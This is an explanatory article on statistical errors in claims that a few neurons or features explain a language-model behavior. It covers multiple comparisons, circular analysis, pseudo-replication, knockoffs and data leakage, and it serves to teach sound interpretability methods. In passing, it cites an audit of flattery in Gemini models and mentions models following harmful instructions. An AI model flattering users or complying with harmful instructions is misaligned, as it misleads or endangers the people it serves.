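# Statistical pitfalls in claims that a few neurons explain a behavior

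## What does it mean to say that a few neurons explain a behavior?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text using billions of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than by engineers. Interpretability researchers try to work out how those weights produce what the model writes. One popular approach is to identify a very small part of the network, sometimes a few dozen units out of several hundred thousand, and link it to a behavior such as recalling a capital city, answering in French or inventing a fact. Such results are fairly easy to produce but surprisingly hard to check. Most of the difficulty is statistical and predates language models. Researchers search a huge number of candidates with a modest amount of data, hoping to find something.

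### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. In most recent papers, "neurons" are the units of the MLP.

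A neuron in a feed-forward block has input weights k and output weights v. Given the vector x of the current token, it computes one number:

a = σ(k · x)

The product k · x is large when x points the same way as k, and σ is a fixed function that, in common versions, flattens negative values to zero or close to it. The number a is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds a times v to the token's vector, and later layers work on the sum. A neuron therefore detects a pattern and adds a fixed output, scaled by its activation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this definition and adds that many newer models multiply in a second, "gating" number. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) counts 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each. Some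 studies, especially older ones, use "neuron" more loosely for one coordinate of the token's vector.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers treat it as a candidate unit of meaning. Claims about features are open to nearly all the same errors as claims about neurons.

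### The usual pipeline

Suppose a company's chatbot apologizes to customers when nothing has gone wrong, and its researchers want to know where in the network this habit comes from. Using standard steps, they collect 2,000 customer messages, half of which drew a needless apology and half a normal reply. They run each message through the model and record the activation of all 300,000 neurons at the last token before the reply starts. For each neuron, they subtract its average activation before a normal reply from its average before an apology, then divide the difference by the usual spread of its activations. They keep the 20 neurons with the highest scores.

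Next they test whether the 20 neurons predict anything by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. The probe is usually logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Many studies combine the scoring and the probing. They train one probe on all the neurons, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty) that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and keep the neurons with nonzero weights.

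The researchers grade the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen apology case above a randomly chosen normal case. The apology probe gets 0.85, where guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1.

Then they ablate the neurons, which means replacing each one's activation with zero, an average or another value while the model runs, to see how the output changes. On 1,000 new messages, the rate of needless apologies falls from 40% to 31%. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide if the ablation made no difference. Here it is less than one in a thousand. The "if" clause is the null, a stated account of what the same analysis would return if the claim were false. This null covers only the ablation and leaves out the earlier search through 300,000 neurons.

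The researchers now write a paper about "apology neurons".

### Detection, cause and localization

The company's claim that "these 20 neurons explain the apologies" could mean three things. It could be a detection claim, that the neurons' activations predict the behavior; a causal claim, that changing the neurons changes the behavior; or a localization claim, that these neurons, and not others, carry the behavior. Most readers will assume localization, because there would be little reason to single out 20 neurons that matter no more than thousands of others.

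To support a detection claim, the neurons must score well on data that played no part in choosing them, and better than simple alternatives do. The claim can hold even if the model doesn't use those neurons to produce the behavior. For example, if the chatbot apologizes mostly to angry customers, a neuron that responds to angry wording will predict apologies very well, even if other neurons alone cause the model to apologize.

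Real networks can also have this gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared three ways of ranking the 768 coordinates of word vectors in a multilingual version of the model BERT by how much they reveal about grammatical properties such as tense and gender. A plain difference of averages was usually the weakest of the three for probing, but it was better at finding neurons that changed the model's output than the method that gave probes the best accuracy from small sets of neurons.

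Their results also show that ablation can miss the effect of neurons on a behavior. In one layer, setting the 50 top-ranked neurons for Spanish gender to zero produced errors on only 1% of words. Shifting the same 50 neurons towards their average values for the opposite gender produced errors on 49%, and in 37% of all cases the model gave the right word in the wrong gender. A causal claim therefore needs to specify the intervention behind it, since an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence that the neurons play no role.

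Even if the causal claim holds, it does not show that the behavior is localized to the selected neurons. In the invented example, more than three quarters of the needless apologies remained after the ablation, so something else in the network must be producing them. Nobody checked whether switching off a different 20 neurons would have cut the rate just as much. A localization claim needs evidence that switching off other neurons, matched in number and kind, does not have the same effect, and that repeating the search on fresh data returns roughly the same set.

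Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw the same distinctions using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates questions about association, intervention, and what would have happened in a single past case. Their example is refusal, in which a model declines harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but that still doesn't identify *the* refusal mechanism. They treat localization as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits a whole class of explanations equally well.

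Interpretability researchers rarely state the assumptions needed to draw a causal conclusion from a measured effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten hand-picked interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating these assumptions. An audit of 30 papers by two human coders found a similar pattern, though some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

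### From the sentiment neuron to hallucination neurons

The best-known early case contains all three claims. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text step by step and keeps a running memory. This one had 4,096 units and was trained without sentiment labels, but one unit took clearly different values for positive and negative reviews. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

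That is a strong detection result. For the causal claim, Radford and his coauthors fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative to match. The evidence was a set of sample texts, with no measured success rate. They also made a localization claim, arguing that one unit must hold almost all the network's information about sentiment because the other 4,095 units added only 0.58 percentage points.

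If adding the other units barely raises the score, that does not show they lack the information, because they would also add almost nothing if they duplicated what the original unit holds. Deleting that unit and measuring how well the rest perform without it can distinguish the two cases. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ran this test in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*.

| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy on Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Accuracy on IMDB |
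|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs lowered its score by half a point on one dataset and did not lower it on the other. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron alone. Comparing 100 units with one is uneven, but Donnelly and Roegiest also found other single units that came close to the sentiment neuron. These results refute the localization claim but not the detection claim. The deletions did not test the causal claim, because they did not change how the network generates text.

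Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked neurons instead of studying single units. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, they trained probes to predict properties such as part of speech from the activations of translation and language models, then sorted the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. For English parts of speech in a translation model, a probe retrained on only the top tenth of neurons reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for all neurons and 80.6% for the bottom tenth. The ranking was informative, but the lowest-ranked neurons still held most of the information the probe needed. Giving each word its most frequent tag, without using any neurons, scored 91.6%. The neurons that ranked highest for these properties were also not the ones that mattered most for translation.

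Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT and similar models in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. In BERT, a probe using 400 of the 9,984 neurons came within 0.2 points of the accuracy reached with all of them on parts of speech. On a harder grammatical task, a probe that kept only the top fifth of its inputs scored 75.1%, and one that kept a random fifth scored 71.1%.

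The claims since then have grown bolder:

- Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tied individual facts in BERT to about four neurons each.
- Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, found neurons that predict the right answer in tasks such as sentiment classification, and showed that adding noise to them hurts performance more than adding noise to random neurons.
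- Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched models with up to 2.29 million neurons and attributed a model's command of a given language mainly to a small subset of them.
- Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand can predict whether a model is making up its answer.

### What the findings are for, and what a false one costs

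Finding a few neurons that explain a behavior could have practical uses. A detector that uses 20 numbers the model already computes needs almost no extra computation, and Gao and colleagues hope that neuron-level analysis will help predict when a model is likely to hallucinate. An auditor might look for the neurons behind a bias, a use Dalvi and colleagues had in mind for gender and race. An engineer might correct one wrong fact by editing a handful of weights, as Dai and colleagues attempted, instead of retraining the model. The survey by Zhang and colleagues organizes more than 200 papers around this kind of program, in which researchers locate the responsible components and steer them to improve the model.

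These uses depend on different claims, so mistakes have different consequences. A detector needs only the detection claim, so it does no harm if its 20 neurons are one of many equally good sets. But if the detection score was an accident of the search or the dataset, the company has a monitor that performs well in the paper but misses cases in deployment. Targeted edits need the causal claim to hold, including on inputs the researchers never tried. Joshi and colleagues warn that interventions that look effective on benchmarks frequently fail when the inputs change.

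An audit that clears a model because a few named neurons stay inactive depends on the localization claim, the hardest of the three to establish. If other neurons can produce the same behavior, the audit can miss it. Missing needless apologies is a nuisance, but missing a willingness to follow harmful instructions, which Gao and colleagues also link to their hallucination neurons, could lead someone to release an unsafe model.

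## How many neurons will look relevant by chance?

The company with the apologetic chatbot kept the 20 highest-scoring neurons out of 300,000. Even if no neuron had anything to do with apologies, there would still be a top 20, and in a search this large their scores would be quite high. The company therefore needs to know how high the top scores would be by chance.

### The arithmetic of a large search

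Suppose researchers test each of the 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B for a relation to some behavior, using the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A neuron with no relation to the behavior has a 5% chance of passing the test. If none of the neurons is related to the behavior, the researchers should still expect about 17,400 false positives (0.05 × 348,160). Even at p < 0.001, they should expect about 350. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

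The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here each neuron would need a p-value below 0.05 / 348,160, or about 0.00000014. To see how demanding that is, suppose the researchers have 300 examples and compute the correlation r between each neuron's activation and a label, which is 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it didn't. The threshold for r follows in three steps:

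1. If a neuron is unrelated to the label, its r varies from sample to sample around zero, in a roughly bell-shaped (normal) curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For n = 300, that is 0.058.
2. A normally distributed value falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from the center 5% of the time. Without correction, a neuron therefore passes if r is above 1.96 × 0.058 = 0.11 or below −0.11.
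3. Such a value falls more than 5.26 standard deviations from the center with probability 0.00000014. With the correction, r must reach about 5.26 × 0.058 = 0.30 in either direction.

If the neurons were independent of each other and none were relevant to the behavior, the strongest correlation among the 348,160 would typically be about 0.27, which is close to that threshold. A neuron with r = 0.25, found by a search of this size on 300 examples, would therefore have a weaker correlation than the best irrelevant neuron typically reaches by chance.

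### Four ways to correct

Bonferroni limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding in the whole search. Holm's procedure limits the same rate with slightly less strict thresholds. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* notes that the gain over Bonferroni can be tiny when m is very large. In Gemma, the threshold for the twentieth neuron would be 0.05/348,141 instead of 0.05/348,160.

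The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. It also sorts the p-values, then looks for the largest rank i at which

p(i) ≤ (i / m) × q

where p(i) is the i-th smallest p-value and q is the false discovery rate the researchers will accept. They report every neuron up to that rank. For example, suppose q is 5% and the last neuron to qualify is number 500. Its p-value is at most 500/348,160 × 0.05, or 0.000072. Irrelevant neurons should contribute no more than about 348,160 × 0.000072 = 25 names to a list with that cutoff, which is 5% of 500. With 300 examples, a neuron can join this list with a correlation of about 0.23 instead of 0.30.

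That makes Benjamini-Hochberg a good way to choose candidates for further study. But it limits the average share of false positives in the whole list, not the chance that a particular neuron is one. If researchers report 500 neurons, about 25 of which are expected to be false positives, and then focus their paper on the three with the neatest explanations, all three could be false.

A permutation test on the maximum statistic builds the null distribution from the data. The researchers shuffle the labels among the examples, which breaks any link between neurons and behavior but leaves the activations unchanged. They then recompute the correlation for every neuron and record only the largest absolute value. 1,000 shuffles give the 1,000 best scores produced by chance in searches of this size. A neuron passes if its real absolute correlation beats 95% of them. This limits the family-wise error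 rate because, as the brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a set of null tests contains a false positive exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold.

The permutation test suits neuron searches for two further reasons. First, formulas for p-values are least reliable when the p-values are very small, as they must be to pass a Bonferroni threshold, and many neurons have activations that are far from normally distributed, staying near zero for long stretches and occasionally spiking. Second, the test works with any pipeline, including one that keeps the top 20 neurons or trains a sparse probe without computing p-values, as long as researchers repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset.

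Neurons in a real model are not independent. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in three searches of Gemma 3 4B, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with some other neuron. Correlation doesn't change the expected 17,400 false hits, but correlated neurons tend to produce false hits together, so one dataset may produce far fewer and the next far more.

| Method | What it limits | If neurons are correlated |
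|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Probability of any false finding | Still valid, but too strict, because near-duplicates count as separate tests |
| Holm | Probability of any false finding | Same as Bonferroni |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of false findings | Guaranteed only if the p-values are independent or positively dependent |
| Permutation test on the maximum | Probability of any false finding | Still valid, and less strict, because each shuffle preserves the correlations |

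The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a variant of Benjamini-Hochberg, is valid under any kind of dependence between tests. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses it to test 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons. The procedure divides the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is roughly the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58, so the threshold for Gemma's neurons is 13 times stricter.

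### A dead salmon and an untrained network

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), a brain-imaging study, is the best-known demonstration of the problem. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. None passed after the researchers controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, even at a relaxed limit of 25%.

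We would expect about eight hits by chance at that threshold. The surplus is not very surprising, since neighboring voxels share noise, so false hits come in clumps. Many imaging researchers at the time relied on a fixed cutoff such as p < 0.001 together with a minimum cluster size. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues object that people used the same cutoffs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, and the cutoffs can't be right for both. They also report that 74% of studies in *NeuroImage* applied a proper correction in 2008, as did between 60% and 75% of studies in four other journals.

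People often cite the salmon study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, partly blame this on the study's only brain image, which shows the uncorrected result. They scanned another salmon and again found clusters that disappeared with correction. But they warn that a cluster produced by noise could survive correction, and recommend showing the size of the effect and the results below the threshold so that readers can recognize noise.

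Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran the equivalent experiment on a language model, using a version of BERT with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. In each layer they took the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated each one with whether the review was positive or negative. Some components correlated significantly with sentiment (p < 0.05), even though the network had never been trained.

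With 300 examples, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to pass that test. Méloux and his coauthors deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Hartman's *Dead Salmons of Interpretability* demonstrates the same problem in an interactive notebook, where about 5% of thousands of tests on pure noise pass until the user switches to the Bonferroni cutoff.

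Correcting for multiple tests solves only part of the problem. Méloux and colleagues distinguish chance error from three other failures: an explanation can fit the network poorly, several incompatible explanations can fit it equally well, or the researchers can measure something other than what they claim. Their random BERT also has the last problem. A probe trained on its activations predicted sentiment better than guessing, and the correction would not remove this result, because even a random network's activations retain some information about the input words.

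### Comparisons that nobody counted

A correction for multiple tests should count every test, and there are usually more tests than neurons. Researchers may try the last token of the question, the first token of the answer, and an average over the whole answer. They may also try several cutoffs for calling a neuron "active", several scores for ranking neurons, and several groups of layers. If they report only the version that worked best, the correction should count every version they tried. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide for a large brain-imaging project, likewise recommends correcting for the different measurements and hypotheses as well as for the locations in the brain.

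Suppose the researchers tried five token positions, three scores and four cutoffs. Those 60 versions of the search bring the number of tests from 348,160 to about 21 million. With 300 examples, the Bonferroni threshold for r rises from 0.30 to about 0.34. When a search is already huge, counting the extra comparisons therefore raises the threshold only a little.

Uncounted comparisons are a bigger problem in the small follow-up tests. If there were no real effect, researchers who ran 60 independent versions of one such test would still have a 95% chance of at least one result at p < 0.05. Versions of the same test overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. Even a modest design has this problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of an experiment with three factors that have two, three and three levels. Testing every factor and combination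 of factors takes seven tests, with a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

One good practice is to declare in advance which tests belong together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped 16 tests, covering two software setups, two models and four datasets, because they all supported the same claim. Seven were significant before correction and six after Holm's procedure. The test that lost significance was a negative control, a task on which the researchers expected an effect near zero.

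### Counting the same case many times

Researchers can also overcount their examples. Suppose they have 300 answers of 50 tokens each and label each answer as true or made up. They could record neuron activations at every token and report 15,000 examples, but tokens in the same answer share a topic, style and label, so the examples are not independent. Treating repeated measurements of one case as independent is called pseudo-replication.

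The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the damage, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to the evaluation of such models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the average number of measurements per case, and ρ is the correlation between measurements of the same case. The effective sample size is the number of measurements divided by the design effect. With 50 tokens per answer and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 15,000 tokens are equivalent to about 2,500 independent examples.

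Overestimating the number of independent examples can make even a Bonferroni correction fail. If the researchers believe they have 15,000 examples, the corrected threshold for r is 0.043. But the standard deviation of the irrelevant neurons' correlations is actually 2.4 times what the researchers assume, so about 3% of those neurons will pass. In Gemma, more than 10,000 neurons would pass despite having no relation to the behavior.

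Templated prompts cause the same problem. "The capital of France is", "France's capital city is" and 20 similar sentences mostly test one fact. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats paraphrases and repeated answers to a prompt as one unit, and reports that counting every row in one of its measurements would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts. Its design effect was 5.15, which leaves an effective sample of about 1,716 and means that the published error margins should be about 2.3 times wider. Pseudo-replication always makes a result look more certain than it is, but it doesn't always create a false one. In this audit, the main effects kept their direction when the researchers analyzed the data by prompt.

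The usual fix is to average the measurements within each question or prompt and analyze the averages. In a permutation test, researchers should shuffle labels between whole answers, never between single tokens, so that the shuffled data keep the same groups as the real data.

Parts of a model can be pseudo-replicates too. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested whether certain weights differ in size between attention heads that copy information from far back in a text and all other heads. The two groups differed by 0.47 standard deviations in LLaMA-2-7B and by 0.50 in OLMo-2-7B. Because heads in the same layer share inputs, Bayram shuffled the group labels only within layers. Although the two differences were almost the same size, the p-value was 0.0001 for OLMo-2 and 0.43 for LLaMA-2, where the difference was no larger than the mix of layers alone would produce.

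### Knockoffs

Testing neurons or features one at a time can also select those that are merely correlated with a useful predictor. If a feature for the word "awful" predicts bad reviews, so will every feature that tends to be active alongside it, and all of them can pass any of the corrections above. The knockoff method tests whether a feature helps to predict the label once the other features are known, while controlling the false discovery rate.

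Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the knockoff method to sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The method creates a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other, and with the other original features, as the originals do. Because the method builds them without using the labels, they hold no information about sentiment beyond what the original features contain.

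Enkhbayar then trained one sparse probe on the originals and knockoffs together and gave each feature a score:

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features that lose to their knockoffs by some margin t therefore estimates how many useless features win by that margin. The method picks the smallest t for which

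(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and keeps the features with W of at least t. This gave 129 features out of 512 at a false discovery rate of 10%. By the formula, at most 11 features can have lost by the same margin.

The 10% guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the original features. Enkhbayar drew them from a multivariate normal distribution, which matches the features' averages and correlations but not the shape of their distributions. Sparse autoencoder features are zero on many inputs, and one of the top-ranked features was active on only 5% of them. A normally distributed copy of such a feature is almost never exactly zero, so the two are not interchangeable. Enkhbayar acknowledges this approximation in the abstract, but says in the list of contributions that the method makes no assumption of normality. The guarantee is best read as approximate. It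 also applies to the average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't mean that at most 10% of these particular 129 features are false, as the paper claims elsewhere.

Enkhbayar chose the 512 candidates from the autoencoder's 32,768 features by keeping those with the highest average activation, because the method needs more examples than features to estimate the correlations. This step didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test towards sentiment. But it excludes more than 98% of the features, including any that respond strongly to a few rare words, and a feature can make the final list because it is correlated with a relevant feature that was excluded.

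Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious. The estimate of a quarter is plausible, given the approximation, but the rest aren't necessarily noise or spurious, because a feature can also miss the cutoff if 4,096 sentences are too few to detect its contribution. Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features have scores 5.4 times larger than the rejected ones, but the method selected them for having large scores, so this is weak support. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences, so it can't show how well the features would predict sentiment in new ones.

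### When everything is significant

Activations are easy to collect, and more data helps rule out chance findings. But it also lowers the correlation a neuron needs to pass the significance test. The table applies the earlier calculation to larger samples. The last column converts the corrected threshold into an AUROC, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative cases and normally distributed activations.

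| Independent examples | Smallest r at p < 0.05, uncorrected | Smallest r after Bonferroni for 348,160 neurons | AUROC of a neuron at the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.503 |

With a million examples, a neuron can pass the strictest correction for multiple comparisons and still be almost useless for detecting the behavior. The relation may be real rather than a false positive, because many neurons in a densely connected network are probably slightly related to almost any behavior. With a large enough sample, even slight relations become statistically significant, so whether a neuron passes the test depends mostly on how much data the researchers collected.

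Ablation effects can likewise be statistically significant but too small to matter. In the invented study, switching off 20 neurons cut needless apologies from 40% to 31% on 1,000 messages. On a million messages per condition, a fall from 40% to 39.8% would also be significant at p < 0.01, but no customer would notice it. Depending on the sample size, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.67 and one with an AUROC of 0.503 can both have a p-value of one in ten million. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and report the effect they found with its margin of error.

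## Were the neurons tested on data that did not choose them?

The company's apology probe scored an AUROC of 0.85. If the researchers picked the 20 neurons and tested the probe on the same 2,000 messages, part of that score comes from how they picked the neurons. Neuroscientists use the terms circular analysis and double dipping for selecting something and testing it on the same data when the selection itself favors a good result.

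### A detector made of noise

Suppose researchers have 200 examples, half of which show a behavior, and 348,160 neurons, as in Gemma 3 4B. Suppose also that every activation is a random number, so no neuron is related to the behavior. The researchers keep the ten neurons that correlate most strongly with the behavior across all 200 examples.

Then they run what looks like a careful test. They divide the examples into ten groups, or folds, of 20. They train the probe on nine folds, test it on the tenth, and rotate until each fold has been the test fold once. This is cross-validation, and it normally gives a fair estimate of accuracy on new data. Here it gives about 84%, for the following reasons:

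1. With 200 examples, the correlations of irrelevant neurons have a standard deviation of 1/√200, or 0.07. The ten strongest out of 348,160 average about 0.31, ignoring the sign.
2. With balanced labels, a correlation r means that a neuron's average activations on the two kinds of example differ by 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations. For r = 0.31, that is 0.65.
3. The neurons are independent of each other, so a probe that adds up their evidence separates the two groups by √10 × 0.65 = 2.06 standard deviations.
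4. A dividing line halfway between the groups puts 85% of normally distributed examples on the correct side. The probe loses about a point because it has to estimate its weights from 180 examples.

The same probe gets 50% on fresh examples. Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem because the researchers used all 200 examples, including the 20 in each test fold, to choose neurons whose noise happens to match the labels. By the same arithmetic, 20 noise neurons chosen and tested on the company's 2,000 messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.72, which makes 0.85 much less impressive.

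The repair is to put the search inside the cross-validation, which makes the selection nested:

1. Set aside one fold of 20 examples.
2. Search all 348,160 neurons using only the other 180 examples, and keep the best ten.
3. Train the probe on those ten neurons and those 180 examples.
4. Score it on the 20 examples set aside.
5. Repeat for the other nine folds and average the scores.

The chosen neurons still fit the 180 examples very well, but that fit is due to chance and doesn't carry over to the other 20, where accuracy averages near 50%.

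Nested cross-validation may choose different neurons in each round, so it measures the performance of the search procedure rather than of any one list. *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* builds a final list from the genes selected in at least a set number of rounds. This is sensible, but it uses all the data, so measuring the final list's accuracy requires new data.

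Settings should also be chosen without the test data. Researchers often try several layers, list lengths or penalties and keep whichever scores best on the test examples. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes this as a bias, though a less severe one than choosing genes on the whole dataset. The usual solution is to pick the settings with a second round of cross-validation inside each training set, before testing the probe on the held-out fold. A sparse probe trained on all the neurons at once needs this too, because its score on held-out data is fair only if that data did not influence the penalty.

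### The winner's curse

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

With 200 examples and 348,160 neurons, the Bonferroni threshold for a correlation is about 0.37. A neuron whose true correlation with the behavior is 0.20 can pass only if chance adds at least 0.17, so its reported correlation will be nearly double the true one or higher. A stricter threshold keeps out more false neurons but exaggerates the correlations of the surviving ones more. The remedy is to measure the effect again on data that was not used to select the neurons. Similarly, researchers who try ablating 50 sets of neurons and report the one that cuts apologies most should repeat that ablation on new messages.

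### What brain scans and tumor genes taught

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked why so many brain-imaging studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Because neither scans nor questionnaires are very reliable, they estimated that the highest correlation one should expect was about 0.74. They contacted the researchers behind 55 articles and got details on 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the trait, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

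Vul and his coauthors showed how little such a number means by searching 3,315 stocks over ten trading days for those whose prices correlated best with the temperature on an Alaskan island. When they averaged the best ones, the correlation was −0.87.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the argument overstated and said it wrongly cast suspicion on the standard methods for confirming an effect. A voxel that passes a proper correction probably has some real relation to the trait. But readers take a correlation of 0.88 as the size of that relation, and the correction does not make that estimate accurate.

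In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues deliberately made nearly the same mistake as in the noise example. People in a scanner judged pictures of objects, in one task as animate or inanimate and in another as pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the scans, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the category of object with over 90% accuracy, and did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy fell to chance for the task but only to about 75% for the category, where the circular analysis had inflated a real effect.

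A second simulation shows that correcting for multiple comparisons does not prevent this. Kriegeskorte and his coauthors simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a proper correction, then compared A with B on the same data. The difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 runs, instead of the expected five or so. They also judged that 57 of 134 imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one circular analysis, though they did not think all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

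Geneticists had met this problem earlier, when several papers reported that two or three genes could classify tumors almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalyzed two of the datasets. For 62 colon samples, a rule with three genes had an error rate of 6.5% when cross-validation left out the gene selection step, and about 15% when cross-validation included it. For leukemia, the error rate rose from zero to about 5%. They then shuffled the colon labels to remove any real link between the genes and the labels. The flawed method still gave an error rate near zero with 128 genes, while the corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, about what guessing gives with 40 tumors and 22 normal samples.

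Researchers can sometimes use the same data twice. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket rules against it, and the definition by Kriegeskorte and his coauthors exempts selection that is independent of the later test. For example, dropping neurons that are zero on almost every input is harmless if the researchers don't look at the labels.

### Leaks in language-model data

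Nested selection works only if the test examples are really new. In language-model datasets, they often aren't.

To collect enough labeled data, researchers sample many answers from a model to the same question. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) sampled ten per question. If they had put a random three quarters of the answers in the training set, practically every question in the test set would also have appeared in training. A probe could then memorize which questions the model gets wrong instead of detecting made-up answers. They therefore kept all ten answers to a question on the same side of the split, and they note that the released code of a rival detector does not do this.

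*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares classifiers that detect harmful replies, takes the same precaution because its dataset contains 16 models' replies to each question.

Even when the data are split by question, a probe can score well by recognizing hard questions in general. Sharma and colleagues therefore also compute the AUROC within each question, comparing right and wrong answers to that question only. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets 0.5 on this measure, however high its overall AUROC. For a claim about "hallucination neurons", the within-question AUROC is more informative, since a neuron that responds to obscure place names could do well on the ordinary one.

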